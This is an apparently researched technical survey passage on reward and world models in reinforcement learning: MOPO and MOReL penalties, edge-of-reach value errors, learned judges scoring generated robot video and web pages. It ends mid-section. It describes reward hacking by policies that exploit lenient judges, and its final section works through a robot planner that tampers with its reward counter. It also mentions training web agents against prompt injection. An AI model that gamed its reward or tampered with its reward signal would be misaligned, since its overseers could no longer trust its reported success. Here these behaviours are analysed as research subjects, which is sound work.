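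A program, not a person, made the judgements in these experiments. It compared each candidate with the true next state and always chose the closer one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe this as a diluted form of ordinary supervised learning. Human judges would make mistakes and miss small errors. On two simple control tasks with continuous states, choosing questions by disagreement did worse than spreading them evenly when each question compared two candidates. There, both candidates tend to lie close together, and disagreement among the copies is a less reliable sign of error.

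Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement but did not train an agent in the repaired models to see whether it found fewer false shortcuts. Combining RENEW with ReQueST could also make some human labels obsolete because, as in Shooter, a reward model fitted to images from one dynamics model may need retraining for images from another.

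## MOPO and MOReL: lowering predicted reward where the data are thin

ReQueST's reward model improves because people answer questions about imagined behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent gets no new answers and can't try anything out. It learns from a fixed data set of states, actions, rewards and next states collected earlier by people or other policies. Hospitals and developers of self-driving cars have large data sets of this kind and good reasons not to let a program experiment. Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft under the same restriction.

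Suppose that medical records contain only moderate doses of a drug, and the reward model wrongly predicts an excellent result for a very large dose. An agent that could experiment would discover the error the first time it tried that dose. An offline agent has only the records, which contain no evidence about large doses, so the error remains and training pushes the agent's policy towards the large dose. Designers therefore have to decide in advance how far the agent should trust predictions that the data don't support.

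*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) lowers the predicted reward where the models are uncertain. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) takes a similar approach but ends the imagined rollout there.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

MOPO stands for Model-based Offline Policy Optimization. It builds on MBPO and trains a policy on short imagined rollouts, each starting from a recorded state. At every imagined step it replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

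r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u estimates how wrong the models may be for that state and action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in Dreamer's λ-return.)

Suppose plan A has a predicted return of 10 with an uncertainty of 6, and plan B has a predicted return of 7 with an uncertainty of 1.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
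| 0 | 10 | 7 | A |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.5 | A |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | B |

The choice changes at λ = 0.6, where both plans score 6.4.

If the uncertainties are true limits on the error, A's true return lies between 4 and 16 and B's between 6 and 8. With λ = 1, each score is the plan's worst case, and the agent picks B, whose worst case is higher. If both predictions were right, this choice returns 3 less than A would have. With λ = 0.5, A's score of 7 is not its worst case, because A could still return only 4.

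### Why the penalised return is a lower bound

Yu and colleagues first assume that the reward function is known, so that all errors come from the dynamics model. Let V be the true value of following a given policy from a state. For each state and action, let G be the average of V over the next states the dynamics model predicts, minus its average over the real next states.

Now imagine following the policy for j steps in the dynamics model and then in the real environment. At j = 0 this gives the true return, and as j grows it approaches the imagined return. Raising j by one replaces a single real transition with a predicted one, which changes the return by γ^(j+1) times the average of G at that step. Adding up these changes gives

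true return = Σ γ^t · E[ r(s_t, a_t) − γ G(s_t, a_t) ]

where the average E runs over imagined rollouts.

Nobody can compute G, because it depends on the true values, but its size has a limit. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no value exceeds r_max/(1 − γ). G is then at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and the real next state. If u is never smaller than that distance, and λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ), then

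true return ≥ Σ γ^t · E[ r(s_t, a_t) − λ u(s_t, a_t) ]

The right-hand side is the return that MOPO maximizes. Every policy therefore does at least as well in reality as its penalised score.

The bound also means that the true return of MOPO's policy is lower than any other policy's by at most twice the total penalty on that other policy's imagined rollouts. If some policy has a true return of 50 and a total penalty of 5, MOPO's policy returns at least 40. The models were trained on data from the policy that produced the recordings, so that policy's penalty should be small, and MOPO's policy shouldn't do much worse than it.

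Yu and colleagues note that the proof extends to a learned reward if u also covers the reward's error. Writing the two errors separately shows how differently they count:

true return = Σ γ^t · E[ r̂ − (r̂ − r) − γ G ]

An error of 1 in the predicted reward changes the return by 1, before discounting. A completely wrong transition can change the return by up to γ r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward. At γ = 0.99, this is 99 times r_max.

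### What the penalty measures

In the experiments, MOPO learns the reward as well as the dynamics. It trains seven neural networks on the recordings and keeps the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out steps. Each network predicts the next state and the reward together, giving a mean and a spread for each predicted value. The penalty is the largest overall spread that any of the five networks predicts.

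This penalty combines the errors in the predicted reward and next state, and the state usually contributes more because it consists of more numbers. If a state has 17 numbers, each as uncertain as the reward, removing the reward's uncertainty lowers the penalty by only about 3%. An action with a well-known reward can get a large penalty because its next state is hard to predict. A falsely high reward can go unpenalized if the networks predict little uncertainty in both the reward and the next state.

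Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has no theoretical guarantee. They therefore treat λ as a tunable setting, which should be larger if the measure underestimates the true error and smaller if it overestimates it.

### MOReL: ending the rollout

MOReL, short for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning, classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. Four networks predict the next state, and the pair counts as unknown if any two of their predictions are farther apart than a threshold. When an imagined rollout reaches an unknown pair, it moves to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and earns a fixed low reward of −κ (kappa) at every step.

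With a threshold of 3, plan A from the example would end in HALT, and no reward predicted beyond that point could raise its return. Plan B would continue. MOPO's penalty, by contrast, doesn't grow with the predicted reward. If the false prediction for A were 100 instead of 10, with the same uncertainty of 6, λ would have to exceed 18.6 for the agent to choose B.

Yu and colleagues see an advantage in MOPO's softer rule because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. MOReL rules out such a detour, even if it leads to the best outcome in the data.

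Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in this pessimistic model can exceed its true return only by a margin that depends on the model's errors in the starting states and known transitions. MOReL's possible loss relative to the best policy depends largely on how soon that policy would reach an unknown state-action pair. If that takes T steps, this part of the loss is at most 2R_max/(1 − γ) times γ^T, where R_max is the largest reward. At γ = 0.99, γ^T is about 0.90 for 10 steps and under 0.01 for 500.

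MOReL's proof assumes that the reward function is known. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that MOPO's main proof does too, and gives a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that learns the reward. MOReL's formal definition gives the step that leads to HALT the ordinary reward, although the accompanying text assigns it −κ. Under the formal definition, a learned reward model could therefore predict a very high reward for that step.

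### Benchmark results in 2020

Both papers used D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. MOPO scored higher than MBPO on 11 of 12 data sets, and on six it had the highest average score of all the methods compared. It did poorly on recordings from a single half-trained policy, perhaps because they contain too little variety to train a good model.

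MOReL averaged 64.4 on the same 12 data sets, compared with 36.6 for MOPO and about 55 for CQL, a leading method without a dynamics model. MOReL also had the best result in 12 of 20 earlier tests. Because MOReL assumes a known reward function and MOPO learned one, comparing their scores provides little evidence about reward models.

Yu and colleagues also tested how much the penalty contributed. In two of their four tasks, the reward differed from the one used to produce the recordings. A simulated half-cheetah that had been running now had to jump as well, and a four-legged "ant" had to run at a 30-degree angle instead of straight ahead. The table gives average returns.

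| Task | No penalty | MOPO's penalty | Penalty from disagreement among the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, original task | 6,409 | 6,406 | 6,449 |
| Walker, original task | 1,421 | 1,916 | 1,924 |
| Half-cheetah, jumping | −981 | 4,017 | 3,577 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 19 | 2,531 | 2,256 |

The penalty made no difference on the half-cheetah's original task and may have helped the walker, whose results varied widely. It mattered most when the agent had to leave the recorded behaviour to do well. Even then, the ant trained with MOPO earned only about as much as the average recording at 60 degrees, and its return was negative at 90 degrees.

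For the D4RL scores, Yu and colleagues tried several combinations of λ and rollout length on each data set and reported the best final performance. A designer with only the offline data couldn't have tuned this way, because it requires running the policies in the environment. The selected values of λ ranged from 0.5 to 5. In the example above, changing λ from 0.5 to 1 was enough to reverse the choice of action.

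### When all the networks are wrong together

The lower bound depends on u being at least as large as the true error, and an ensemble can't guarantee this. Networks with the same design and training data often make the same mistake. Suppose the recordings show a robot at speeds up to 3, with a reward equal to its speed. Every network may extend this pattern and predict a reward of about 10 at a speed of 10, even though the real robot would fall over at that speed. If the five predictions range from 9.8 to 10.2, a penalty based on disagreement barely lowers them.

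MOPO's own measure has a related weakness. The networks learn the spread from the scatter in the recordings, so the data don't determine what the spread should be for states missing from the recordings.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often lead to lower performance and poor generalization. *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (2024) describes uncertainty as difficult to estimate and the estimates as often inaccurate. Its method instead trains the value function towards a lower expectile, a kind of average that gives extra weight to poor outcomes.

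### Failure with a perfect model

To test whether model errors were the whole problem, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true one and kept everything else the same. With no uncertainty left, the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and a later method called MOBILE all become zero, so the three methods reduce to the same procedure.

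This procedure failed badly on most data sets. On one set of walker recordings, the score fell from 115.2 with MOBILE's learned model to 7.7 with the true one. Scores fell by more than 80% on five of nine data sets and stayed nearly the same on only two, both from the half-cheetah.

Sims and colleagues traced the failure to the value function. To limit model errors, these methods use rollouts of only a few steps, often one or five. The agent updates its value estimate for each state and action with

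Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action that the policy would take there. Some states are so far from the recordings that a rollout can reach them only at its last step. They appear in the updates as s′ but never as s, so the agent uses their values without ever correcting them. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states.

If the initial value estimate for such a state is too high, the error spreads back to earlier states. At γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 at the end of a five-step rollout adds about 95 at the start. The policy then learns to head for the overrated state, so more such states enter the training data and the estimates keep growing.

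To rule out false rewards as the cause of inflated value estimates, Sims and colleagues compared the average reward per step under the learned and true models on three data sets. The averages were 4.89 under the learned model and 5.01 under the true one on the first data set, 2.37 and 2.44 on the second, and 3.96 under both on the third. The value estimates had grown beyond 10 billion, which at γ = 0.99 would require rewards of about 100 million per step, so small errors in predicted reward can't explain them.

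They then built a simple two-dimensional world with exact dynamics and rewards, and limited rollouts to 10 steps instead of the full 30. The agent improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began to aim for states outside its experience, and finally ignored the rewards. Supplying correct values for only the edge-of-reach states solved the problem, although these made up just 0.4% of the states in training.

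### Lowering the value instead of the reward

The proposed fix, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains an ensemble of value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest estimate of the next state's value in every update. The estimates are similar for states where the value functions get regular updates and differ at the edge, so taking the minimum lowers the estimate mainly there.

With the true model, RAVL scored 103.5 on the walker recordings where the earlier procedure had scored 7.7. With learned models, it averaged about 77 over 12 D4RL data sets, compared with 80 for MOBILE and 70 for MOPO. (These are newer versions of the data sets, so the scores aren't comparable with those from 2020.)

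Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties worked mainly by accident, because uncertainty about the dynamics tends to be high far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also lie. The experiments with the true model support this conclusion, but high uncertainty and edge-of-reach states overlap only partially. On three data sets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions ranged from 0.27 to 0.49.

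Model errors also remain a separate problem. Sims and colleagues say that learned models are unusually accurate on these benchmarks and other tasks may combine both problems. In their tests on camera images, they kept an uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL because the penalty improved performance.

### Longer rollouts

Another response is to make rollouts longer, so that the value estimate at the end counts for less. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty and uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the final value estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and under 0.01 after 512.

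Their method, NEUBAY, ends a rollout when the networks disagree too much, which signals high uncertainty, and uses the value function to estimate the remaining reward. Unlike MOReL, it doesn't assign a low reward there. On 33 data sets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading methods that deliberately lower their estimates, and it achieved the best result so far on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they overestimated values, which supports the diagnosis of Sims and colleagues.

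As with TD-MPC2, a longer horizon makes the estimate depend more on predicted rewards and lets errors in predicted states build up for longer. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same trade-off, where the drawback of many short updates is that they accumulate errors in value. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) found that model errors need not grow exponentially if the policy reacts to the simulated states. For example, a policy that corrects a tilt in the simulation can keep a small error from growing, unlike a fixed sequence of actions.

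### Separating reward error from state error

Recent methods often combine these older ideas. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a framework that can combine MOPO's penalty, MOReL's early termination of rollouts and other components. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a gradual penalty within a trusted region and ends the rollout when it leaves that region.

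Such penalties often depend on uncertainty about states, even when the agent subtracts them from the reward. In *MOBODY* (2025), the reward model trains on both real and predicted next states, much as Talvitie's did in Shooter, but the penalty depends only on how much seven networks' predictions of the next state differ. If those predictions are similar but the reward model overestimates the state's reward, the penalty does not correct the error. *Permutation Equivariant Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (2025) presents a method for buying online advertisements with two separate terms, one that lowers the predicted reward according to the model's uncertainty and another that uses the lowest value among the predicted next states.

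An agent that can still act in its environment can use the same uncertainty as a reason to explore. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues) adds this uncertainty to DreamerV3's reward as a bonus and discards imagined rollouts with too many uncertain steps. In its example, predicted rewards diverge from the true ones once a rollout goes well beyond familiar states. Its ensemble also predicts the next observation in compressed form, not the reward.

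Ni and colleagues isolate uncertainty about reward in a problem with two choices and no dynamics. The recorded data contain only the first choice, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The predictions of an ensemble of reward models differ about ten times as much for the second choice as for the first. With a large enough penalty, the agent always picks the first choice, even when the second would give a higher reward. The penalty protects the agent from falsely high predictions, but it also makes the agent miss high rewards that were predicted correctly.

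Without the penalty, the agent trains on the full range of rewards that are possible according to the ensemble. It learns to try the second choice briefly once deployed, then keep whichever choice yields more reward. It loses a little reward when the second choice is worse and gains much more when it is better. But this requires that the agent can observe its rewards after training and that a bad first attempt is survivable, whereas a very large dose might kill the patient.

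## Robots and web agents that score imagined futures with a learned judge

A robot in a kitchen or a program that shops online often receives no rewards, unlike offline agents, which learn from recordings that contain them. Some developers build such robots and programs from two large pretrained models. One predicts the result of an action as video, text or a latent state. The other, a judge, replaces the reward model and scores the predicted result.

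Dreamer's reward model learned alongside its world model, from the environment's rewards. A judge usually learns from real images or text but then has to score generated ones, which can contain things that never occur, like the misshapen explosions in Shooter. An imagined success can be false for two reasons. The prediction may correctly show a failure that the judge scores as a success, or it may show a success that would not happen. Experimenters can tell these apart by having the judge score the real outcome of the same actions, which leaves only the judge's errors, or by having people score the generated outcome, which leaves mostly prediction errors.

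### V-JEPA 2-AC: distance to a picture of the goal

In *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), the user gives the robot a photograph of the desired result, and the robot chooses actions whose predicted outcome resembles the photograph. This comparison takes the place of a trained reward model.

The team, mostly at Meta, first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a dynamics model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. These recordings had no rewards and no labels for the task or its success. To choose actions, the planner minimizes

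E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

where z is the latent state of the current camera image, s is the position of the gripper, P is the latent state that the dynamics model predicts after T actions, and z_g is the latent state of the goal photograph. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all the numbers in a latent state, about 360,000 of them. In terms of the decision rule from the first section, every imagined step has a reward of zero and the last state has a value of −E.

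The planner uses the cross-entropy method, with 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds. In the timed comparison, it planned only one action ahead and took 16 seconds per action. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the training data. After each action, the robot takes a new image and plans again.

They tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with 10 trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded demonstrations and was also given goal images.

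| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 15% / 0% | 65% / 25% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 15% / 70% | 75% / 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 15% / 10% | 80% / 65% |

Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video generation model, scoring candidates by a distance in its latent space. Planning each action took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates, and the robot never picked up and placed either object.

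The pick-and-place tasks needed two photographs besides the one of the final goal: one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The robot worked toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final goal for 4. A planner that looks one action ahead chooses the action that immediately makes the scene look more like the photograph, and reaching for a cup may not do that. People therefore supplied part of the plan by choosing the extra photographs.

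In one reaching task, Assran and colleagues plotted E for many possible movements. The correct movement was 10 cm, but E was lowest at about 5 cm. Such an error is fairly harmless if the robot plans again after each step. The plot can't show whether the error came from the prediction or the distance measure, because E depends on both. Encoding real photographs taken after each movement would separate the two causes.

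### When a small distance is not success

A distance gives more weight to whatever takes up more numbers in the latent state. Suppose ten numbers describe the arm and one describes the cup. A plan that moves the arm to the pictured position but leaves the cup behind might be wrong by 1 in a single number, for a total distance of 1. A plan that delivers the cup but leaves the arm slightly to one side might be wrong by 0.2 in each of ten numbers, for a total distance of 2. The planner picks the first plan because its distance is smaller, even though it fails to deliver the cup. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, in which a network can read an object's position accurately from the latent state even though the position barely affects the distance.

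In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran the test that separates the two errors. They studied LeWorldModel, which also plans by latent distance to a goal image, on a simulated task of moving a cube. They took decisions from failed attempts, reset the simulator to the moment of each decision, and carried out another of the planner's candidate plans. They then encoded the real outcomes of the original plan and the alternative, and compared both with the goal.

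| Distance to the goal image | Chosen plan, which failed | Alternative, which succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| First decision, real outcomes | 207 | 345 |
| Second decision, real outcomes | 227 | 81 |
| Second decision, predicted outcomes | 2.9 | 55 |

In the first decision, the chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from its goal and the alternative left it 1.5 cm away, but the planner's distance measure scored the failed outcome as closer. The planner would therefore have preferred the failed plan even with a perfect dynamics model. In the second decision, the distance measure ranked the real outcomes correctly, but the dynamics model predicted that the failed plan would end almost exactly at the goal.

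These are selected examples. In a wider set of comparisons on the cube task, latent distances put physical states in the wrong order 45.5% of the time, and predicted outcomes of different actions were in the wrong order 14.5% of the time. The two tests use different comparisons, so the percentages don't show which error caused more failures. Zeng and colleagues' remedy uses true object positions from the simulator during training, among other changes. It raised success on this task from 69.7% to 81.7%.

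Distance also misleads when the direct route is blocked, because two positions on opposite sides of a wall may look almost alike even though the path between them is long. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel succeeded about 90% of the time on a simple task when the goal was 25 steps away, but less than 30% of the time at 75 steps. The paper attributes the failures to the straight-line distance, since the latent states still contained the necessary information. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared three planning objectives. The one that predicted spatial distance best, with a score of 0.99, led to 88% success. Another scored 0.82 but led to 98% success, because it better reflected whether the agent could get from one place to the other.

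### WMPO: practising inside a generated video

A success classifier avoids some of these problems because it can learn which details matter. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used one in *WMPO* to train a robot policy entirely inside generated video. The policy, OpenVLA-OFT, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It had first learned to imitate 300 demonstrations of each simulated task.

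The world model is a video generator that Zhu and colleagues adapted to respond to robot actions. Its first training data showed mostly successes, so it could not depict failures reliably. They therefore trained it further on 128 or 1,280 real attempts by the policy. Training then repeats four steps.

1. Starting from real images, the policy outputs eight actions and the world model generates the next eight frames. This continues until the attempt is complete.
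2. The program generates eight attempts from each starting point, and the classifier labels each one 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. The program discards any group in which all eight labels are the same, since such a group offers no comparison.
4. Each remaining attempt gets an advantage, which is its label minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The policy becomes more likely to repeat actions with a positive advantage.

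The classifier is a pretrained video network that takes eight frames at a time, which Zhu and colleagues then trained on real attempts. The positive examples were the last eight frames of successful attempts, and the negative examples came from earlier in successful attempts or from anywhere in failed ones. To judge a whole attempt, the classifier slides an eight-frame window through it one frame at a time and accepts the attempt if any window scores above a threshold, so one misleading window is enough for a failed attempt to count as a success.

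Zhu and colleagues report an F1 score above 0.95 on every task and conclude that the classifier effectively limits reward hacking. They don't specify whether the test clips were real or generated. F1 combines the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded with the share of successes that the classifier accepted, so it depends on how common success is. Suppose a classifier accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures. With equal numbers of both, its F1 is 0.95 and 5% of accepted attempts are failures. That share rises to 17% if the policy succeeds 20% of the time, and to 72% if it succeeds 2% of the time.

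On four simulated tasks, the original policy succeeded 33.6% of the time on average. WMPO raised this to 47.1% with 128 real attempts and to 57.6% with 1,280. The best alternative, which learned directly from the same numbers of real attempts, reached 37.3% and 42.4% respectively. Some of the improvement came from behaviour absent from the demonstrations. For example, when a square piece hit the stick it was meant to fit over, the trained policy lifted the piece, realigned it and tried again.

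On a real robot, success at a similar task with 5 mm of clearance rose from 53% (16 of 30 trials) to 70% (21 of 30). That is too few trials to measure the gain precisely.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the same actions on the real robot and in the generated video and compared the results by eye. The video usually matched the real outcome, including some failures. In one case it was accurate until the last frame but didn't show the square jamming, so even a perfect judge would have accepted the clip. They describe such cases as relatively rare on their validation data, but they don't report testing the policy with real outcomes in place of the generated video, or with correct scores in place of the judge's.

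### One false success among eight attempts

WMPO's way of comparing attempts can give a single false success a large influence on training. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail but the classifier marks one as a success, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, more than either true success in the first group. Without the mistake, the program would have discarded the group. On a hard task, most groups contain only failures, so such mistakes can supply much of what the policy learns from.

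Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, reduce the reward for clips that look unreliable, much as MOPO did for uncertain states. They trained a network to estimate how far a generated clip departs from what would really happen, on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing generated clips with recordings of the same actions. The reward R then becomes

(1 − αH) R

where H is the estimated unreliability and α sets the strength of the reduction. Suppose α = 1, and a group of eight contains one true success with H = 0.1, one false success with H = 0.8 and six failures. Without the reduction, both successes get an advantage of about 1.6. With it, the true one gets 2.4 and the false one 0.2.

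The same formula has no effect in a group without a true success, where a false one does the most harm. The false success's reward falls from 1 to 0.2, but the standard deviation falls in proportion, so the advantage stays the same.

On three groups of tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the method had an average success rate of 63.7%, compared with 56.8% for WMPO. On a real robot it succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, five more than the original policy. Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each group of tasks by comparing success rates. Without a simulator, a designer could make that comparison only by running the robot.

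### How often judges accept failures

WMPO's classifier learned from attempts at the task it judged. Many newer systems instead use a general vision-language model, which takes images and text, to judge whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded robot attempts, nearly all from real robots. The best judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, was 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The judges did well when success meant an object had visibly moved, but none exceeded 0.60 when it depended on contact between parts, as in assembly. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to answer "success".

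Some judges reject successes more often than they accept failures. *OSCAR* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 50 successful and 50 failed real attempts, and it accepted 10% of the failures and rejected about a third of the successes. A judge's errors also depend on its instructions and the cutoff for success. *VLAW* (2026) found that a smaller model was too optimistic when asked for a plain yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced the false successes.

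Some of the mistakes would be obvious to a person. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. It gave another robot 2 out of 5 for successfully opening a drawer.

A policy trained on a learned judge's scores can learn behaviour that the judge wrongly rewards. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language judge often reported success too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that policies trained with general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mostly by finding behaviour that looked like progress. With the paper's own specialised judge, failures more often came from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from. In all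 these results, the judges saw real or simulated attempts. If they scored futures imagined by a world model, the world model's errors would add to their own.

### When the video invents the success

*DreamTrue* (2026) had people judge the generated clips in order to measure the world model's errors alone. Four robot policies supplied 240 action sequences on three two-armed tasks, and a simulator provided the true results. The comparison models often showed a completed task when the grasp had actually failed. According to the line fitted to their results, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. With *DreamTrue*'s own model, which trains on counterfactual actions, the figure would be about 9%. That model's average error in success rates was 7.1 percentage points, down from 12.9.

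Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show how such errors affect training. As their policy trained in generated video, its imagined success rate kept rising while its success rate in the actual test environment lagged behind. The policy had moved away from the behaviour the world model had learned from. Jiang and colleagues then collected 1,000 new attempts by the improved policy and retrained the world model on them, after which the two success rates agreed more closely.

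On two groups of LIBERO tasks, the source of the data mattered more than the amount. With 1,500 attempts by the original policy, final success averaged 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the same policy raised it to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. Across all four groups, Jiang and colleagues started from a policy trained on one demonstration per task and reached 69.5% success, compared with 50.9% for their run of WMPO and 40.5% for the original policy. Their method also did better than WMPO on all six real-robot tasks.

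They also replaced their usual judge, a small classifier that looks at a single generated image, with a vision-language model that graded progress from 0 to 10 over four images, keeping everything else fixed. The new judge sped up early learning but led to similar final success, and it made generating attempts about three times slower. This suggests that the judge was not the main limit. But both judges saw the same generated images and neither gave ground-truth scores, so the comparison would not have revealed errors they shared.

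A judge can also look for impossible events. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) describes a judge that has to name the cause of the outcome before deciding on success, with options such as "grasped", "teleported" and "vanished". This should make the judge less likely to accept a cup that just appears in the right place. But judges that look for faults can also report ones that aren't there. *RoboGaze* (2026) tested standard vision-language judges on 914 generated clips that people had checked, and on average they were right about only 17% of the clean clips. Adding a step that checks each reported fault raised this to 85%.

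*ThinkWorld* (Kim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a proposed movement when its imagined result resembles the next part of a real recording, instead of using a success judge. The recording is a true reference only for the action that someone actually took, so a different but equally good result gets a lower reward.

### WebDreamer: describing a click before making it

Web agents face a similar choice, with text instead of video. A click can send a message or place an order, and often nobody can undo it. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, which has a language model describe what each candidate click would do. A language model then scores how far the described result would advance the task, and the agent makes the click with the highest score. To buy the cheapest blanket in a shop, for example, the agent might compare sorting the list by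 price with opening the first item.

The paper reports substantial gains on three benchmarks over agents that act without such a comparison. WebDreamer was competitive with tree search on the real pages and four to five times more efficient. Its developers also trained a smaller model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million synthetic web interactions. Dreamer-7B predicted about as well as GPT-4o, then a leading model.

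These results measure the description and the scoring together. If one language model does both, it can make a mistake about a website in the description and then fail to penalize that mistake in the score.

Later systems use the judge for more than scoring. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), the judge returns a confidence score and a reason for each simulated click. If no score reaches a threshold, the agent uses the reasons to propose new clicks and simulates those. The agent may therefore reconsider an action that the judge scored too low, but a mistakenly high score ends the search immediately.

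The strongest test of the prediction comes from *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), which argues that a description helps an agent choose only if it distinguishes the results of different clicks. In the paper's example from a discussion site, WebDreamer described the result of the wrong action. *WebWorld* (2026), a model that generates the next page's full structure, mostly repeated parts that the click did not change.

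The training data consist of 7,730 points at which recorded agents had taken different actions from the same page, so the real result of each action is known. The world model describes the result of one action. A second language model then sees this description and two real pages, and has to pick the page that followed the action without seeing the task, the starting page or the action itself. If it picks correctly, the world model gets a reward of 1.

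This test measures prediction separately from any judgement of progress. The new model did better on it than earlier web world models, and also improved the ranking of fixed sets of actions and success on full web tasks. A remaining weakness is that training rewards a description for any difference that identifies the page, even one unrelated to the task, such as a changed advertisement.

### The same judge on predicted and real pages

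*AdvSim2Real* (2026) comes closest to a full separation for web agents. It trains agents in a predicted web to resist prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone has hidden in a page. The same language model judged the agents' runs in the predicted web and in a real browser, where a strict check also compared the results with the correct answers.

In the real browser, the judge accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of the runs that failed the strict check, depending on the version of the agent, and rejected none that passed. But 35.6% to 51.8% of paired runs succeeded only in the predicted web, and at most 2.4% succeeded only in the browser. The judge's leniency on real pages can explain only a small part of that gap, so most of it must come from the predicted pages or from greater leniency in judging them.

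With this training, the share of runs in which the agent never submitted the required form fell from 16.2% to 2.0%. The share in which it submitted a form with at least one wrong value fell less, from 58.0% to 50.7%.

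## Two reward models that fit the same data: the task or the reward signal

When a web agent or a robot acts on a falsely predicted success, someone can check the real result and correct the model that predicted it. But a reward model can also be wrong in a way that no ordinary result reveals. Suppose a warehouse robot has to put parcels on the right shelves, and a counter on the wall registers each correct parcel and sends a reward of 1 to the learning program. One reward model might learn that a correctly shelved parcel earns 1 (the task model), and another that the reward is whatever the counter shows (the signal model). As long as the counter works, the two models make identical predictions, so more recordings wouldn't show which one is right.

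The two reward models predict different rewards if the robot alters the counter, which it never does in the recordings. Suppose altering it takes one step, after which the counter shows 10 at every step, whatever the robot does. The table gives the predicted rewards over three steps, without discounting.

| Plan | Signal model | Task model |
|---|---|---|
| Shelve parcels | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
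| Alter the counter | 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

A planner with the signal model alters the counter, while a planner with the task model shelves parcels, even if both have the same perfect dynamics model. Altering the counter is an example of reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces the reward. The two reward models are a hackable pair, as defined earlier, because they rank these two plans in opposite orders.

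The planner's choice also depends on how far ahead it looks. A planner that looks only one step ahead shelves parcels under either model, because altering the counter earns nothing on the first step. Over two steps, the signal model predicts 10 for altering the counter and 2 for shelving, so a planner using that model alters the counter.

A planner could also average the two models' predictions, weighted by probability. If the signal model has probability p, altering the counter scores 20p and shelving scores 3, so the planner alters the counter when p exceeds 0.15.

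### Why more readings don't help

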